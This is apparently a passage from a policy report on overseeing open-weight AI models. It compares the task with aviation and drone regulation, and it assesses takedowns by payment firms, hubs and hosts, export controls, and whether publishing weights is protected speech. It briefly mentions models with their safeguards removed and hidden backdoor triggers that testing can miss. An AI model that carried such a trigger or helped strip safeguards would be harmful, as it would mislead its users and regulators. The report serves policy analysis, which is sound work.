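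| Accounts that made models without safeguards, as counted by 10a Labs | 1,055 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned models with a declared parent in the 2025 census of Hugging Face | 191,072 | About 5,300 |

If the unit oversaw only frontier developers, it would have at least three people per company, a much better ratio than the FAA's one inspector per 5.3 organisations. To cover the makers of models without safeguards at the FAA's ratio, it would need about 200 people. At one working day per model, checking every fine-tuned model in the census would take all 36 staff about 24 years, and people would have uploaded many more models by then.

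The comparison is rough. The AI Office has other staff, national authorities oversee most deployers, and software can test models but cannot inspect an undercarriage. Model evaluators and aircraft inspectors do quite different jobs. But the gap is so large that better software alone is unlikely to close it. With its present staff, the EU can examine a few developers closely, but any duty on thousands of modifiers would have to rely mostly on self-reporting.

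### Which certificate fits which AI actor

Williams and colleagues discuss the supplemental type certificate in an appendix. The other aviation certificates also have rough counterparts in AI, though some fit much better than others.

| Aviation approval | Closest AI actor | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Upstream developer | Well: one organisation tests a design that many others will use |
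| Production certificate | Account that reposts or compresses models | Poorly: exact copies need no factory, though compressed ones may behave differently |
| Supplemental type certificate | Modifier | Well for a company such as Cursor, badly for a hobbyist |
| Approval to make parts | Maker of adapters | Partly: an adapter changes a certified product, but anyone can make one at home |
| Operating certificate | Host or deployer | Well for commercial services and large organisations |
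| Repair-station certificate | Firm that fine-tunes or maintains models for clients | Fairly well, and the client could stay responsible for the result |
| Pilot's or mechanic's certificate | Staff who supervise an AI system | Weakly: EU law asks for competent people in high-risk uses but does not license them |

The supplemental certificate is attractive because it lets a modifier rely on what the developer has already proved. Williams and colleagues' scheme would do the same. For this to work in AI, the developer must have made a safety case and shared enough of it. A company that modifies a 737 can consult public standards and a certified design, while one that modifies an open-weight model may have little more than a model card.

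It is also unclear what the certificate would certify. Aviation standards took decades to develop, and engineers can usually say how strong a part must be and test whether it is. Evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A certificate based on weak tests could give customers and officials unjustified confidence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

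Aircraft are easy to count because each one is expensive, carries a registration mark, and has to use airports where other people can see it. The United States has about 309,000 of them, while Hugging Face alone has more than three million public models, each of which can be privately copied any number of times. A person can run a small uncertified model on a laptop, but to fly an uncertified airliner they would need a runway, fuel, a crew and an insurer, and any of the people involved might ask questions.

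The most important difference between aircraft and AI models is how easily models can be copied. The rule against building an aircraft from an approved design without a licence and production approval works because building one takes a factory. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy the model without needing anything comparable. If the FAA revokes a repair station's certificate, airlines stop sending it aircraft, so it can do little further harm. But when a regulator takes down a modifier's account, the modified model may already be on thousands of other machines.

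Aviation safety rules are written mostly to prevent accidents, on the assumption that the people involved do not want the aircraft to crash. Governments deal with hijackers through separate security measures, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. Certification is therefore much better suited to preventing accidental harm from AI than deliberate misuse.

Aviation is also easier to regulate across borders than AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states, and a country can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airliner land. Even so, FAA inspectors have had difficulty visiting foreign repair stations. AI has no comparable treaty, and a country has no practical way to stop its citizens from downloading a model from abroad.

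### Small drones

Drones resemble open-weight models more closely than airliners do. They are cheap, amateurs own many of them, and people can alter them or build them from parts. The FAA could not scrutinize each one as it does a 737, so it imposes lighter duties on a very large number of people.

Owners must generally register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and any smaller one they use for work. Registration costs $5 and takes a few minutes online. People who fly drones for work must also pass a test. The FAA counts 492,313 drone pilots, about a third of its total for all pilots. A registration duty for AI modifiers, such as the one Williams and colleagues propose, could be about as simple as registering a drone. An authority would then know whom to warn about a newly discovered danger, but registration would not establish that any model was safe.

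Most registered drones must also use Remote ID, a kind of digital number plate. In flight, the drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and height, and the location of its operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, and the authorities can match the number to the register. Owners of older drones can attach a separate transmitter or fly only in designated areas. The rule took effect for operators in September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because transmitters were hard to get.

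The FAA regulates hundreds of thousands of drone owners, but it also requires manufacturers to build Remote ID into most new drones, so an ordinary buyer complies with almost no effort. This developer-focused rule has the same weakness as refusal training in an open-weight model. It works by default for people who don't want to evade it, but a determined person can disable the transmitter or build a drone without one.

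How many people comply is much less clear. The FAA's workforce plan counts drone pilots but gives no compliance rate for registration or Remote ID. A register cannot supply one by itself, since

compliance rate = registered drones / all drones that should be registered

and the people who ignore the rule are missing from the top of the fraction and hard to count in the bottom. The size of the register is therefore evidence that mass registration is feasible, not that most owners obey.

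Enforcement has been uneven as well. Collins (2025), in *Federal Aviation Administration*, told Congress that GAO still had open recommendations for the FAA to improve its work on counter-drone technology at airports and to communicate better with law enforcement about drones. Better communication matters because a drone's identification signal does little good if police officers don't know how to read it.

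Researchers could still estimate compliance by watching an area with radar or cameras and checking which drones were broadcasting. Nobody can do this for models on private machines. A developer could build an identifying signal into a model's output, but an investigator would have to obtain the output to find the signal, and anyone who held the weights could try to remove it. A rule like Remote ID would therefore work best for AI services that deal with the public, because an authority can at least see that they exist.

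In 2025, the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The agency would set standards for the flights and certify the automated data services that many operators would share. There should be far fewer of these services than drones, and an operator who needs one to fly legally would have a reason to choose a certified one.

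## Attempts to act through model hubs, hosts, cloud providers and payment firms

Model hubs, commercial hosts, cloud companies and payment firms all provide something that modifiers or their customers need, and there are far fewer of them than there are modifiers. A card company, for example, can threaten a whole website by refusing to handle its payments. Some of these companies have already cut off harmful models or the sites that offer them. Judging whether this worked requires knowing how many harmful models were available before, how many were available afterwards, and how many reappeared elsewhere. Hardly any case has good figures for all three.

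### Payment firms and Civitai

The news site 404 Media reported that people were using Civitai, the hub for image models, to make images that might count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML, whose computers generated images for the site, first introduced new restrictions and then ended the relationship in December 2023, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai was still selling image generation in 2025, so it evidently found a replacement.

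Payment firms had more influence. In April 2025 Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped content showing real people from earning money and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments stopped on 23 May despite these changes, which prevented users from buying the site's currency or starting memberships.

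That month Civitai went further and banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe. Because Civitai faced both pressures at once, we can't tell from this case what either would have achieved alone.

Many Civitai users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art, but payment firms could put pressure on that site too. In July it "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and for depicting celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Card companies can put pressure on each new site that users move to, which a single hub's ban cannot do. The drawback is that private firms decide what people may publish, and these restrictions covered lawful pornography as well as abuse.

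American officials have tried to use this power specifically against abuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes a 2025 letter in which 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to refuse service to sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it deleted models of real people, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had reposted more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The figure does not show what happened to the rest. Deleting the models without notice would have made copying harder, but it would have been less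 fair to uploaders whose models were harmless.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for similar movement in a much broader group of image models. They searched eight hubs for 99 terms, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one major hub restricts. About three-quarters were for sexual content, and 935 depicted real people. That last figure can't be compared with Hawkins and colleagues' total, because they counted everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues counted only what their search terms brought up. It therefore doesn't show that the bans removed nearly all such models from the hubs.

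Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day many of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs and links to copies of their files. That day's additions to CivArchive made up nearly half of the harmful models added across the eight hubs that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it looks more like copying, because Civitai still gained 446 new harmful models in May, compared with 451 in April. Many of these new models probably broke none of Civitai's rules, which allow sexualised poses, the largest category in the study. The tightening was therefore less of a failure than the figures suggest.

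By May 2026, 997 of the 8,318 harmful models on CivArchive (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive. These figures don't measure the share of banned models that survived, because they exclude any that nobody had archived.

The bans probably made abusive images harder to get for people who cannot run a model themselves. Civitai generated images on its own site, whereas someone who finds a file on Hugging Face still needs a suitable computer or another host. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that users of the message board 4chan often asked others to make sexual images of real people and seldom got them. It also found a brief rise in the sharing of models and guides in July and August 2025, which may have come from former Civitai users. Its monthly counts of image requests begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot be compared with requests before it. None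 of these studies measured what matters most to victims, which is how many images people made before and after the bans.

### Sites and apps that generate nude images

Governments can also act against the services that casual users rely on. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen popular "nudify" sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The office said in 2025 that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. That is a substantial result for one city's lawyers, but it doesn't show whether use fell, because visitors may have moved to the remaining sites or found new ones.

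App stores have removed similar products. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs, and Apple then removed 28. These removals matter most for users who would not know how to install a model, such as schoolchildren. They do not affect the model, so the app's developer can release a new one or move to a website.

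Mr.DeepFakes, a large site where people commissioned sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 because a service provider withdrew. Civitai had survived the loss of OctoML, so the effect of a supplier's withdrawal depends on how easily the site can replace that supplier.

### Why copies outlast removals

Taking down an original model does little once other people have reposted it. If a search finds and removes each copy with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is

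P = 1 − pⁿ

If each copy of a model has a 90% chance of being removed, independently of the others, a model with only one copy has a 10% chance of surviving, while a model with ten has a 65% chance. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the producer whose models repackagers copied most often averaged about ten copies per model, including the original.

The large repackager whose account disappeared from Hugging Face had released 936 compressed models. 10a Labs concludes that copies of them persist elsewhere, but gives no count. This is plausible, since anyone who had downloaded a model could repost it.

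When a hub removes a model, it can also search for every identical copy by the file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share the hashes of models they have banned. This should work well for adapters, which people often repost unchanged, but it would miss most copies of language models, because compression changes the file and therefore the hash. To catch those, a hub would have to compare weights or rely on what the uploader wrote.

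Hugging Face users can upload files without describing them. CivArchive linked to Hugging Face files in 942 repositories, about 80% of which had no description or an empty one. Wang and colleagues point out that Hugging Face depends heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file they can't identify. But only 424 accounts had uploaded these files, few enough that Hugging Face could investigate the accounts by hand.

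Repackaging of language models is concentrated enough to offer similar leverage. Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. If those accounts stopped accepting models without safeguards, existing copies would remain but new ones would appear more slowly, at least until someone else took over. The largest of the three runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, so there is demand for a replacement.

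Ollama, which also operates a library of ready-to-run models, may be a better place to act. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and before new software made safeguards much easier to remove. This timing suggests that removing a model from the library would deter some application builders even if the file remained available elsewhere, though it does not prove that easy access caused the growth.

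GitHub has less to remove. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub that used the harmful image models, but only six stored the model files and only 15 were designed for harmful services. GitHub could delete those 15 without affecting many legitimate projects, but the makers of the deleted projects could still get the same models from a hub.

### What a commercial host can do

Hosts have more control than hubs, because every request passes through their machines. A host can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and refuse to run particular derivatives. Nobody can make a person running a private copy do any of this. That person can also switch off a filter that comes with the model, which a customer can't do on a host's server. Only 45 of the 1,141 full image models in the study by Wang and colleagues included a common safety filter,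 and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

Some hosts do not seem very selective. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of the harmful image models in Runware's catalogue and two in SogniAI's. They identified the models by name and did not test the hosts' own filters, so a catalogue entry does not prove that a customer could make the advertised images. The hosts also do not publish how often anyone uses these models. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts screen each model before offering it, record where it came from, and run their own filters.

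Voluntary measures will not help where a lack of safeguards is the selling point. Venice.ai, a commercial host, paid the maker of the Dolphin models to produce a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, and also sells access to GPT, Claude and Gemini. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or the commissioned model, including at least one imitation of the criminal chatbot WormGPT. A legal duty to screen requests could cover Venice, which is easy to find and takes payments, but would not cover the 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model on Hugging Face.

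Logs and filters burden honest customers too. Many firms choose open-weight models to keep their data private, and a host that records every request holds information that someone could steal. A sensible rule might limit how long hosts keep logs and require closer checks only for the most capable models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open models but argues that the firms providing access, such as hosts, are often best placed to act.

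### Customer checks

Even the best-resourced companies may know little about their customers. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order also covered the company's foreign employees, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

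The episode was a poor test of customer checks in general, because nationality is unusually hard to verify and Anthropic had no time to prepare. A host could more easily confirm a company's name and address when the company opens an account. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large models. The proposal mainly concerned people renting computers to train models or carry out cyberattacks, so it would not have covered every customer who sends questions to a hosted model.

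Identity checks would work best for models that need expensive machines. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so most users have to rent a server or pay a host, and the server company or host could check who they are. But someone who wants to avoid a check can run a model with eight billion weights on a laptop. A check cannot reveal what someone intends to do, though it gives investigators a name if something goes wrong and may deter people who want to stay anonymous.

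According to a commentary in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check everyone who downloads one, which would defeat the purpose of releasing it. Applying the checks only to hosts avoids this problem, but anyone who wants to evade the checks can still download the model.

### Export controls and liability for hosts

Khawam argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 American rule on exports of advanced model weights excluded weights that were already public. The government withdrew the rule that May. Controlling a host is legally different, and lawyers have asked whether letting someone use a model on an American server counts as an export.

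The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived several ideas for acting against Chinese models, including putting their developers on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says the list limits what listed companies can buy from the United States. That is how the list normally works, so a listing would not by itself stop an American from downloading a free model file.

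Sanctions might reach hosts more directly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said they are "on the table". Moonshot's licence includes a clause, written to earn money, that requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with the company. Sanctions would probably prevent American hosts from signing, which could give Washington influence over who serves Kimi K3.

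Officials also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The case for it is that hosts are few, can afford to test the models they run, and profit from running them. But no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, since ordinary testing can miss a secret trigger. Cautious hosts would probably drop Chinese models. Some of their customers might then use the Chinese developers' own services, which would send more data to China.

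By August the White House had taken a different course, at least in its voluntary testing framework. Axios reports that the framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Whether to restrict Chinese models was a separate question that remained unresolved.

### Proposed bans on open-weight models

Supporters of a ban on Chinese models cite possible hidden backdoors and weak security. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites the White House science adviser's statement that Moonshot may have covertly copied American models through distillation (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, replies that the leading closed developers want the government to eliminate their competition. A second commentary in Just Security opposes shutting down American open-weight development because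 the rest of the world would then build on Chinese models.

Enforcement of a ban would be uneven. People can get the model files from many sites and run them offline, as Tom's Hardware explains. Fine-tuning and distillation also blur the line between foreign and domestic models. Curious users connected Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, but an inspector might well have missed the link. Large companies like Airbnb and DoorDash would mostly obey because they have lawyers and auditors, but a criminal who already has a copy would not. Even MacCarthy, who favours safety duties for open models, calls a ban a terrible idea.

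Restricting a model before its release has a better chance of working. A 2025 Senate bill would forbid developers to deploy a covered model, or release it as open source, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The US could enforce such a law far more easily against Meta than against Moonshot. The Chinese government could restrict Moonshot's releases, and Sharma reports that it is considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models.

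### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

American opponents of release restrictions often rely on a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and needed government permission to publish it. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it. According to a Lawfare essay, a district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but their court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding.

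Those who want First Amendment protection for weights can argue that researchers publish them, much as Bernstein published Snuffle, so that others can study and build on their work. Another Lawfare essay warns that courts may strike down AI laws under the First Amendment if lawmakers aren't precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

The opposing argument is that people can read source code, while a file of weights is billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and people mostly download it to make a machine work. Another Lawfare essay argues that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of an insect that none of OpenAI's engineers knows anything about, so its answer is hard to see as a message from them. The essay accepts that weights and outputs may have some protection, but not enough to rule out all safety laws.

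Vagle recommends free-speech protections for any licensing system. These could resemble protections in other areas of law, which have included a short deadline for the official decision, quick court review, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. They would slow a regulator down but would not prevent it from testing a model before release.

The objection is strongest against an order that stops Hugging Face from posting a file, because posting is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. It should be weaker against a rule that requires a host like Fireworks to check its customers, since that rule would govern a commercial service and leave the file available. Rules on the government's own purchases raise the fewest problems. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing,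 including an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.
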